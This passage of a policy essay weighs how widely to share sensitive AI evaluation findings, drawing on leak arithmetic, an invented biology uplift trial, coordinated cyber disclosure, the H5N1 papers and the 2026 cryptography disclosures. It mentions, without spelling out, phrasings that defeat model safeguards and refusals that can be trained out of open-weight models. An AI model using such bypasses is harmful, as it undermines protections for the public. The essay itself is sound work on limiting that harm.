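An extra recipient changes the outcome only if the first n all keep the secret and the new one leaks it. If each recipient has a chance p of leaking, the extra one therefore adds p(1 − p)^n to the chance of a leak. Multiplying this by the harm a leak would do gives the smallest benefit that would justify including that person. If p is 0.5% and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm, on the scale the holder also uses for benefit, the first recipient must bring 5 units of benefit, the eleventh about 4.8 and the 201st about 1.8.

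The bar for adding a recipient falls as the list grows because the model counts the damage from a leak only once. With 200 recipients, the secret has probably leaked already, and a second leak of the same file adds no damage. The total still matters when deciding whether to add more people. The 201st recipient adds little expected damage only because the first 200 already account for 633 units.

Judging one person at a time can also make the holder too cautious. Suppose each person on a list would bring 4 units of benefit. The first person fails the test because telling them adds an expected loss of 5, so the holder shares with nobody. Yet sharing with all 200 would bring a benefit of 800 and an expected loss of 633. Sharing with only 50 would be worse than either choice, with a benefit of 200 and an expected loss of 222. In practice, short lists are favoured because the benefit usually drops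 quickly after the first few names, who are the people able to act on the information.

Publication is simpler to judge because the full loss of 1,000 units is certain. Publishing is justified only if the total benefit to everyone is larger than that.

### What the rule leaves out

Real leaks are often correlated. If ten people read a file on one server, and the only danger is a break-in to that server, the formula overstates the risk by counting it ten times. But shortening the list of recipients doesn't reduce a shared risk. Suppose the server adds a 3% chance of a leak to the individual risks above. The total for ten recipients is then 7.7%, and cutting the list to five only reduces it to 5.4%. Snowden and Teixeira were shared risks of this kind because they maintained the systems they took documents from.

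Theft by outsiders is another omission. A capable thief will look for the least secure recipient, so one careless laboratory may matter more than the number of recipients. The thief may also steal the file from the developer, even if the developer has shared it with nobody. The real number of recipients includes everyone who handles the material, so a government office with 20 readers counts as 20 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translators, machine-translation services and annotation platforms all add places where a multilingual evaluation can leak.

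If the information is already public, a leak does much less harm, and perhaps none. Some harm can remain when the document collects scattered facts or draws attention to one of them. The chance of a leak also grows over time. If each of ten recipients has a 0.5% chance of leaking the document in a year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 22%.

Nobody has measured p for evaluation results. Manning was one leaker among several hundred thousand SIPRNet users, which suggests that p is far below 0.5%, although most of those users probably never looked at the cables. But even a tiny individual risk adds up in a large enough group. If 450,000 people each have a one in 450,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is again about 63%.

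The benefits of sharing are just as uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that over-sharing burdens people with information they have no clear use for, so an extra recipient may bring no benefit. It also warns that information can fail to reach the people who most need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it.

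### An invented uplift trial

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model with 160 novices. Half have the model and the internet, and half have only the internet. Over several weeks, they attempt laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous work. The design loosely follows a real trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), but the results here are invented. With the model, 24 of 80 people finish the tasks, compared with 8 of 80 without it, and the developer concludes that the model has crossed its threshold for biological risk. The logs show that most of the gain came at a single step, and that some participants found a way to phrase requests that got past the model's safeguards.

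| Part of the result | Audience if the trial finds uplift | Audience if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success rates and risk level | Public | Public |
| Design, participants' backgrounds, limitations | Public | Public, in more detail |
| Name of the model | Public after the developer fixes the safeguards | The same |
| Hours of elicitation and general techniques | Public | Public |
| Detailed elicitation methods | Trusted network | Public, apart from anything hazardous |
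| Success rate at each step | Trusted network | Public |
| Full threat model | Trusted network | Trusted network |
| Task materials and answer keys | Developer and evaluators | Developer and evaluators |
| Phrasing that defeats the safeguards, and transcripts that contain it | Engineers who can fix it, and a government tester who checks the fix | The same |

The rule can help decide how long each list should be. Suppose a leak of the success rates at each step would do 1,000 units of harm, because an attacker would learn from them which problem to take to the model. Ten people already have them, in government offices and other developers' biology teams. Adding an eleventh would need to bring 4.8 units of benefit. An academic who is curious about the figures would bring only 3, but one who could use them to design a better test would bring 10 and should get them. Publishing the figures might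 bring 400 units of benefit altogether, well below the harm.

The phrasing that defeats the safeguards is much more dangerous, so suppose a leak of it would do 20,000 units of harm. Sharing it with even the first recipient must then bring at least 100 units of benefit. The engineers who can fix the problem easily qualify, and so does a government tester who will check their work. Another developer's policy team probably doesn't, although its engineers might if their own model has the same weakness. In contrast, publishing the overall success rates might do 10 units of harm by attracting some unwanted attention and bring 200 units of benefit to customers and health authorities.

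The units are invented, so the exact cut-offs mean little. The exercise is useful mainly because the holder has to write down what each person would do with the information, and remove from the list anyone who has no entry.

### If the trial finds no uplift

Now suppose that 9 of 80 people finish the task with the model and 8 of 80 without it, and that no step stands out. The success rates at each step no longer help an attacker much, so the harm from a leak might fall from 1,000 units to 50. Publishing them would still bring at least 400 units of benefit, since outsiders need them to check the claim that the model lacks the ability. The developer should therefore publish them.

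A finding of no uplift makes facts about the tested model safer to share, but it does not reduce the risk of sharing facts about biology or other parts of the result. The threat model still describes how someone could do harm with any capable model. Publishing the task materials would still spoil later tests. The phrasing that defeats the safeguards still works, and it might work on a stronger model too.

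The developer also has to word such a finding carefully. In the real trial, Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with AI got through. The developer could accurately report "no significant effect" from these figures, but "no uplift" would overstate the result.

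Hong and colleagues published much more about their uplift study than the Forum's tiers suggest. Under the tiers, in-depth methods would stay private or within trusted networks, but the researchers named the models and released the task descriptions, success criteria and analysis code. The Forum had helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, alongside experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The researchers had also made publication easier before the trial began by choosing harmless materials and tasks that did not combine into one procedure. Developers that want to publish most of a result should design their trials similarly.

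Researchers have also been fairly open about more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found substantial uplift on computer-based tasks and publicly reported that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with potentially harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The Forum's tiers would let a developer tell a trusted network, in general terms, that safeguards had failed, but they do not clearly allow the developer to tell the public.

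### Common errors in sorting

An easy mistake is to restrict a whole document because of its most dangerous paragraph. In the invented trial, this would restrict the overall success rates along with the phrasing that defeats the safeguards. A health official who would bring 20 units of benefit by reading the headline finding would then be refused access, because the test for the whole document requires 100. Restricting the whole document can also make the dangerous paragraph less safe, because many people have good reasons to read the rest, and everyone who gets access will see that paragraph too. The holder should put the dangerous parts in a separate file with its own list of readers, and write the main report so that it makes sense without them.

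The opposite mistake is to release items that look harmless separately but together reveal the hazard. Suppose the developer names the model in its model report and lists the tasks in order in a methods paper. Then one of its researchers gives a talk with an unlabelled chart in which one bar is much taller than the others. Anyone who has seen all three can work out which model to ask about which step. Redaction can fail in the same way, for example if a sample question hides the name of a virus but cites a paper about it.

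AI may make it easier to combine scattered information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI systems may become able to reproduce parts of restricted biological tools from published papers, documentation, benchmark datasets and open-source software. Before each release, the holder should therefore compare the new item with everything it has already published about the evaluation. It could give the full set and a capable AI model to a colleague who did not work on the trial, and ask what the colleague can work out. If the colleague identifies the step in the invented trial, the holder should remove the chart from the talk.

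## Disclosing cyber findings in stages while defenders fix the weakness

A method for exploiting a software flaw is dangerous only while people still run the flawed version. Once the maker has released a patch and most users have installed it, the technical details are useful mainly to researchers and other programmers. Whoever holds a cyber finding can therefore share it with more people over time, which is much harder with a biological finding.

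Under the illustrative rule for adding recipients, the benefit a recipient must bring falls as owners patch their systems. Take the same assumed figures, a 0.5% chance that each recipient leaks and 1,000 units of harm from a leak on the day of discovery. The first recipient must then bring 5 units of benefit. Once owners have patched 80% of the affected systems, a leak might do only 200 units of harm, and the first recipient needs to bring only 1 unit. In practice, harm probably falls more slowly than that, because the systems that stay unpatched often belong to the organisations that an attack would hurt most.

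Attackers can study what a patch changes to work out what weakness it fixes, so the days just after its release can be more dangerous than the weeks before.

### Private report, deadline, fix, publication

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The finder sends the software's maintainer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and sets or negotiates a publication date. The maintainer writes and tests a patch. If the flaw affects many vendors, or the maintainer doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can step in. The patch and a short advisory normally come out together, and the full technical account follows immediately or some weeks later.

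Disclosure deadlines vary widely. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the vendor patches in time, the team gives users another 30 days to update before it publishes the details. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days. AI developers now have their own policies for flaws their models find in other people's software. Anthropic's default is 90 days, while OpenAI chose in 2025 to leave its timelines open-ended.

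Without a deadline, a maintainer who doesn't want to pay for a fix could keep the finding secret forever. Before the deadline, the rule is close to need to know. After it, anyone who wants to keep the details private has to give a reason, which is what the WMD Commission wanted for intelligence reports.

Two newer practices let outsiders know that a finding exists without telling them what it is. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within a week of reporting a flaw. This resembles the catalogue entries proposed for intelligence, and it lets companies that build on the product prepare for an update. Attackers also learn which product to search, though that doesn't narrow the search much if the product is large. The other practice is to publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short fingerprint that reveals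 nothing about the text but lets the publisher prove later that the text existed when the hash was published. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A deadline sets when information may spread, but until then people also need to know how far they may share it. Security teams specify this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The protocol's current version dates from 2022.

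| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use for a flaw that a model finds during an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals present or addressed | A call in which testers show the maintainer how the flaw works |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The written report, while engineers prepare a patch |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Instructions that let a security firm protect its customers early |
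| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not public channels | A warning to other security teams that a patch is coming |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The advisory and, later, the full account |

A recipient must ask the source before sharing more widely than the label allows. The labels aren't legally binding on their own, so a holder who wants a remedy for a leak also needs a contract. A holder can also easily underestimate the audience, because a security firm that receives a TLP:AMBER report may pass it to thousands of clients. For an evaluation result, TLP:AMBER+STRICT is usually safer until a patch exists.

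### Leaks from Microsoft's partner programme

Microsoft started its Active Protections Program in 2008 to help customers who are slow to install patches. The program gives vetted security companies technical details of upcoming patches, so that their products can detect attacks as soon as the flaws become public. This trusted network has many members, some in countries whose governments also want the information.

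The first well-documented leak came in March 2012. An Italian researcher, Luigi Auriemma, had found a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March and warned customers to expect working attack code within 30 days. Within days, code that could crash unpatched machines appeared on a Chinese website, and Auriemma recognised data from the original report in it. Microsoft traced the leak to a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and expelled it that May.

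The leak didn't undo most of the benefit of sharing early. The patch was already available, the code could crash a computer but not take it over, and other members had been able to prepare their defences. The leak did leave customers less time to install the patch. Something distinctive in the file made the leak traceable, which is a good reason to give each recipient of a sensitive result a slightly different copy.

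If the suspected leak of 2025 happened, it did much more damage. In May a researcher demonstrated flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. According to the Zero Day Initiative, programme members received details on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July, the day before it released the patches, and attributed attacks to three groups based in China. Researchers eventually counted more than 400 compromised systems.

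The timing is suggestive, but nobody has publicly proved that a member leaked the details, and attackers may have found the flaws themselves. The July patches were also incomplete, and attackers got round them until Microsoft issued emergency fixes about two weeks later, so much of the harm would probably have happened without a leak. If a member did leak the details, sharing them early helped defenders little with these flaws, because attackers would have had the same head start. Microsoft patched more than a hundred other flaws that month without a similar problem, so the programme probably still did more good than harm.

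Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Since 2021, China has required such reports within 48 hours. Those members would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch. This seems a better response than the 2012 expulsion, because a member in China may have to pass a finding to the state even if its staff are honest. The change also came rather late, since Microsoft had already investigated a possible leak from the programme in 2021, after attacks on its Exchange email software.

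### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

In June 2017 researchers at Google told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm about design flaws that could let one program read another's private data. The flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, affected most modern processors, and fixing them required changes to operating systems, cloud services and the chips' internal software. The companies involved agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018.

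The repair work revealed the secret. Developers of the Linux operating system discuss changes on public mailing lists, and outsiders noticed a large, hurried change with oddly little explanation. An AMD engineer then explained in a public note why AMD's chips did not need the change, which narrowed the possibilities further. The Register published an account on 2 January, and the companies released the details the next day.

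The embargo had lasted 216 of its planned 222 days. The largest companies still got nearly all the benefit, since the big cloud providers had already protected much of their equipment and Microsoft could release its Windows update early. But some smaller cloud companies and operating system projects got no benefit because they had not been told about the flaws during the embargo. The US government's computer emergency team also learned of the flaws only when the public did. Intel told Congress that it had not notified the team earlier because it had seen no sign of attacks. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the government.

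Leaving people out probably did more damage than the early collapse. Intel also had to tell customers in late January to stop installing some of its updates, which were making computers restart unexpectedly. More recipients might have caught this problem, but including them would have raised the risk of the secret coming out in the autumn, when far fewer fixes were ready.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

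The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a harder case, because they lie in mathematics rather than in one company's code. The companies told the US government first. By October, Anthropic had paused further work of this kind, according to a source quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Rumours also began in October, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a newsletter's running check of the claims. The first posts suggested that AI companies might be able to break RSA, a method that protects much of online banking and shopping.

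The findings became public on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed faster migration. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet services company and one of the eight, wrote that the company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

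Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard about the discovery through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had found it and why the details were secret.

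Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their part only on 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they had restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not identify the algorithms. Johnson pointed out that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the discoveries broke these algorithms completely or only weakened the assumptions behind them.

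A separate discovery added to the confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published theoretical results about lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had first shown the results to the government and to a review group of outside cryptographers. Outside experts then judged the work interesting but no threat to systems in use. So within a few days the public heard that AI had found weaknesses in the new standards and that everyone should hurry to adopt those standards. Both statements were reasonable, but officials and the companies took several days to make clear that the statements concerned different findings.

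### What outsiders could do with so little information

Network operators could start work using the NSA's guidance, which told them to record which cryptographic methods each system uses, remove certain ones and move to the new standards. For systems that could not yet move, the guidance suggested stronger versions of older methods as a stopgap. Most individuals only had to accept software updates. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic.

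Outsiders found it harder to decide how fast to move their systems. The NSA wanted its operators to speed up immediately, while the NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. A US executive order from June had already set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew what the weaknesses were, said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. An operator who noticed that date might reasonably treat it as better guidance than the official timetables.

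Experts also tried to work out which algorithms were affected. Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the methods the NSA told operators to look for with those it accepted as stopgaps in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The comparison led Valsorda to conclude that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. This inference is plausible but not certain. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe the methods operators were told to look for as broken, and that the government does not currently approve any of them for national security systems, so the list may just repeat existing rules.

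Other hints differed slightly. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter said the research had not broken the common 2,048-bit form of RSA. If Valsorda is right, withholding the algorithm's name kept it secret for less than a day, and if not, some engineers are now replacing the wrong systems first. The Linux developers had the same trouble in 2017, when their repair work revealed roughly where the flaw was.

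After the announcement, Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost about 20% of its value in a week, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026). The price had been falling since September, so the announcement cannot explain the whole decline. There was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to steal bitcoins, and owners had no way to judge the risk for themselves.

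In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, criticised how the government handled the announcement. Soghoian complained that NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian cryptographic standards, issued one short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. According to Soghoian, the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Soghoian wanted the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and warned that a rushed migration would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

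The case for withholding the methods is strong because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. Withholding everything about severity is harder to justify. Saying that an attack would need, for example, the resources of a large government would have helped hospitals and banks set priorities without telling attackers how to proceed. The companies and agencies also set no date for disclosing more, and because they kept the dates of discovery secret, outsiders couldn't tell how long the embargo had lasted. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring the older cryptography, which may give operators a better idea of the urgency.

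The affair also changed what the companies may study. By early December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, two sources told Reuters. The agency was considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require US security clearances for sensitive work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. One of the sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. If the pause lasts, American defenders may get less warning of new weaknesses that researchers elsewhere can still look for.

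### The proposed clearinghouse

AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Each flaw needs a private report, and many of these reports go to volunteers who maintain free software. Several AI developers may also report the same flaw separately, since their models examine the same popular programs.

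A June 2026 executive order required the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. A clearinghouse could combine duplicate reports, confirm that a flaw is real before contacting the maintainer, and prioritize the most urgent flaws. It could also find out who is responsible for fixing a flaw when the testers don't know whom to tell.

It is unclear whether the clearinghouse is operating. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention it when they described how they reported the cryptographic weaknesses, and the NSA took the lead in public. This is only weak evidence that the clearinghouse is not operating, because such a sensitive discovery might have bypassed an ordinary reporting office. Before relying on the clearinghouse, a developer should find out whether it accepts reports, how quickly it passes them on and whether maintainers have received any.

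The clearinghouse would hold unpatched flaws in the world's software in one place, which would make it extremely attractive to foreign intelligence services. Its administrators would also have the kind of access that Snowden and Teixeira abused. It would be safer for the clearinghouse to delete the technical details as soon as the maintainer has them and keep only a record of the report and its deadline. If agencies that break into foreign computers can read the reports, developers may worry that the government will delay a fix to exploit the flaw first.

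### Weaknesses that outlast a patch

Some owners cannot patch quickly even when a fix exists. Hospitals and water companies run old equipment they can rarely switch off, and some devices can't accept updates at all. The NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection now could mean costly hardware replacement later. Britain's NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. A standard 90-day deadline is too short for many of these owners. The holder of a finding can give them more time, or publish advice on isolating the equipment while withholding the technical details.

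No later fix protects an encrypted message that somebody has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. The harm from a leaked method stays high for those messages, however many systems have moved to the new standards. Valsorda's first priority was therefore to protect new traffic, so that adversaries would at least stop adding to the messages they could later read.

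Coordinated disclosure also deals with one flaw at a time, while an evaluation may find that a model has become better at finding flaws in general. A maintainer can patch the flaws found in the test, but the model can go on to find others. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A private report to a single vendor could not have conveyed that warning. Whoever has such a finding should publish the model's overall level of ability early, because defenders everywhere need to plan for it, and keep only the individual flaws under embargo.

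The developer can also delay wide access to the capability itself. According to Axios, OpenAI did this with Astra by giving trusted testers the model's strongest cyber capabilities first. The delay helps only if those testers use the time to find and fix flaws in software that other people depend on, and it loses most of its value once a comparable model is available elsewhere.

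## Restricting biological findings that cannot be patched

A software flaw stops mattering once people install the fix, but the nearest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine. The first authorised Covid vaccines took about eleven months in 2020, even with enormous funding and the virus's genetic sequence already public, and health services needed many more months to reach most people. Governments also can't vaccinate everyone in advance against every virus somebody might make.

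The harm from a leaked biological method therefore stays high for years, and nobody can withdraw the method once it is public. Under the illustrative rule for adding recipients, each one might need to bring almost as much benefit a decade later. The cumulative chance of a leak also keeps growing. If ten recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the method in a year, it reaches about 63% over twenty years. A list short enough for a 90-day embargo may be too long for a secret with no end date.

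Delay still has some value. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on a virology test for AI models, notes that governments can use the time to stockpile protective equipment and plan a rapid response. These measures help against many diseases, so officials can begin them knowing the headline finding but not the method.

### Findings that somebody can still fix

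Some biological findings concern a barrier to harm that somebody may be able to repair, such as the safeguards of a model that runs on its developer's own servers. According to AI Frontiers, the developer has to define which questions the model should refuse, write examples to train the model and its filters, test them with experts and install them in every product. This can take months, which is a good reason to keep the details of a weakness private until the work is finished.

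Another barrier is the screening software that DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer is ordering part of a known toxin or dangerous virus. In 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign known toxins so that this software often missed them. They worked entirely on computers. As in coordinated disclosure, they first told people who could fix the problem, then spent about ten months helping to develop and test a patch. The updated software caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. *Science* published the study in October 2025 without its most hazardous data.

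| Finding | Who can reduce the danger | When to release the details |
|---|---|---|
| A phrasing that defeats the safeguards of a hosted model | The developer | After the fix, once a tester has confirmed it |
| The same weakness in an open-weight model | Nobody, for copies that people have downloaded | No obvious date |
| Designs that DNA screening misses | Software makers and DNA suppliers | After suppliers update, except for designs that still get through |
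| A model's general skill at laboratory problems | The developer, by limiting access, and health bodies, by preparing | Headline finding early, hazardous answers never |
| A way to make a virus more dangerous | Nobody quickly | No obvious date |

### The dispute over two bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to restrict a biological finding began in 2011. Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. The natural virus rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. According to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), NIH did not realise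 how sensitive the results were until the groups submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review the papers. The board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, in a statement included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

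In December 2011 the US health department passed on the non-binding advice. It also promised to set up secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need, such as flu researchers and public health officials. The editors of both journals wanted to see how this would work before deciding whether to cut anything, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

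### Why nobody built the channel

The government started too late. Scientific American reported that the arms control scholar John Steinbruner had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years earlier and realised that the government would need such a channel. Officials had to design one in a few months while two journals waited.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They discussed who would run a channel for sharing the redacted details, who would qualify for access, and how laboratories in many countries could keep the details confidential. They found no practical way to set up such a channel quickly. They also noted that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing parts, because the methods were not new. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for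 these two papers, although a channel might be useful for future ones.

Restricting the papers could also have reduced the sharing of virus samples. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks shared samples under a 2011 agreement that promised them a share of the benefits from research. Gottron and Shea warn that some countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to send samples.

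Export control law also made it harder to share the papers with foreign experts. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), an NPR report, explains that basic research is normally exempt from these controls as long as scientists share it freely. The two groups lost that exemption when they agreed to limit circulation. Foreign experts needed special US and Dutch licences to read the revised papers at the board's next meeting, and they had to hand back their paper copies. An AI developer that plans to show a biological result to a few foreign experts should check whether export controls could apply.

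Gottron and Shea also noted that nobody had decided who would store the details, how to punish a recipient who passed them on, or what to do about later papers that built on them. They thought enough federal investment might solve these problems.

### The reversed vote

When the board met again in March 2012, officials told members that legal and security obstacles ruled out giving the details to only some people. The choice therefore seemed to be full publication or none, which WRVO describes as one big reason for the board's change of mind. The board also had revised versions of both papers to consider, along with unpublished data about the natural virus and a classified briefing. Members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some revision.

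NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers did not show how to make a virus that was highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals, so they saw little risk of misuse in the near term. They expected the details to help health officials look for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and worried that secrecy would harm international cooperation. The minority believed someone could directly misuse Fouchier's data. They doubted flu surveillance was good enough to use the details, and feared that officials might look for the laboratory changes and miss more important ones.

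The minority had a good point about surveillance. Even Kawaoka thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for specific mutations, which suggests that many laboratories could have managed without the exact details. But there was no channel for sharing the details selectively, so withholding them would have kept them from everyone who could use them. One dissenting member complained that a flawed review process had produced flawed decisions. Outsiders can't easily judge that complaint because some of the evidence was classified.

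*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after Dutch export controls delayed it. *Nature*'s editors said that in future they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers. *Science*'s editors and all the members of the board, regardless of how they had voted, supported an international system based on need to know.

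The government never set up a system for sharing the findings with vetted readers, so the dispute didn't test whether such readers can keep a biological finding secret. It did show that a promise of restricted access is of little use if the holder of the findings hasn't already settled who qualifies and whether the law allows it.

### Later US policy

Since 2012, US policy has concentrated on decisions before an experiment begins. Just before the board's second vote, the government told agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could ask researchers to redact a paper voluntarily, classify the work or end its funding. NIH identified ten projects of concern at outside institutions, seven of which involved flu.

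In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it introduced a special review for research on enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes these steps and a May 2025 presidential order that called for stricter rules. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects a month after the order.

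*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and could seriously harm society. An independent body will review proposals that might fall under the ban, and agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed rules. Infectious disease experts worry that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

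The policy gives much less guidance on publication. Researchers' safety plans can include telling a journal about sensitive work before submitting it, and journals "could consider" stricter review. The policy does not create the access channel that the board requested in 2012. It also exempts most purely computational research, so it probably would not cover an ordinary test of what an AI model knows about biology.

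If nobody does a dangerous experiment, there is no result to leak. An AI developer can't avoid the problem this way, because a model has the same abilities whether or not anyone tests them.

### A private test of laboratory knowledge

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test with 57 virologists. Many of the questions came from problems the experts had faced in their own laboratories, and the developers tried to make the answers hard to find with a web search. Publishing the full set of questions and answers could therefore help someone fix a dangerous experiment that had gone wrong, and could also spoil later tests. The organisations have kept the question set private but published scores, a description of the test and an example.

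For a human comparison, they gave virologists questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. The results in April 2025 were:

| Model | Share of experts it outperformed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 75% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 95% |

Those models are now old. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) ranked the open-weight model Beam among the top performers on the test's text-only questions. This result is not directly comparable with the 2025 results, because the full test also includes questions with images. But it shows that a developer outside the original project can get a score, either by running the private test or by having an evaluator run it.

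Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train the refusals away.

The 2025 results concerned models that were already on sale to the public. Publishing the headline finding may have drawn some attackers' attention to these models, but it also gave developers and governments a reason to act. AI Frontiers argued that the models increased biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because they offered hundreds of millions of people skills that only a few hundred top virologists had before. That conclusion depends heavily on how much a lack of knowledge stops people from making biological weapons.

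In a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to AI had no significant effect on how many novices completed the core tasks. Only nine of the 153 participants completed them, four with AI and five without. This suggests that a model can outperform most experts on a written test without making a novice competent in the laboratory, although the trial used models from mid-2025 and models have improved a great deal since then.

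### Proposals to restrict models and data

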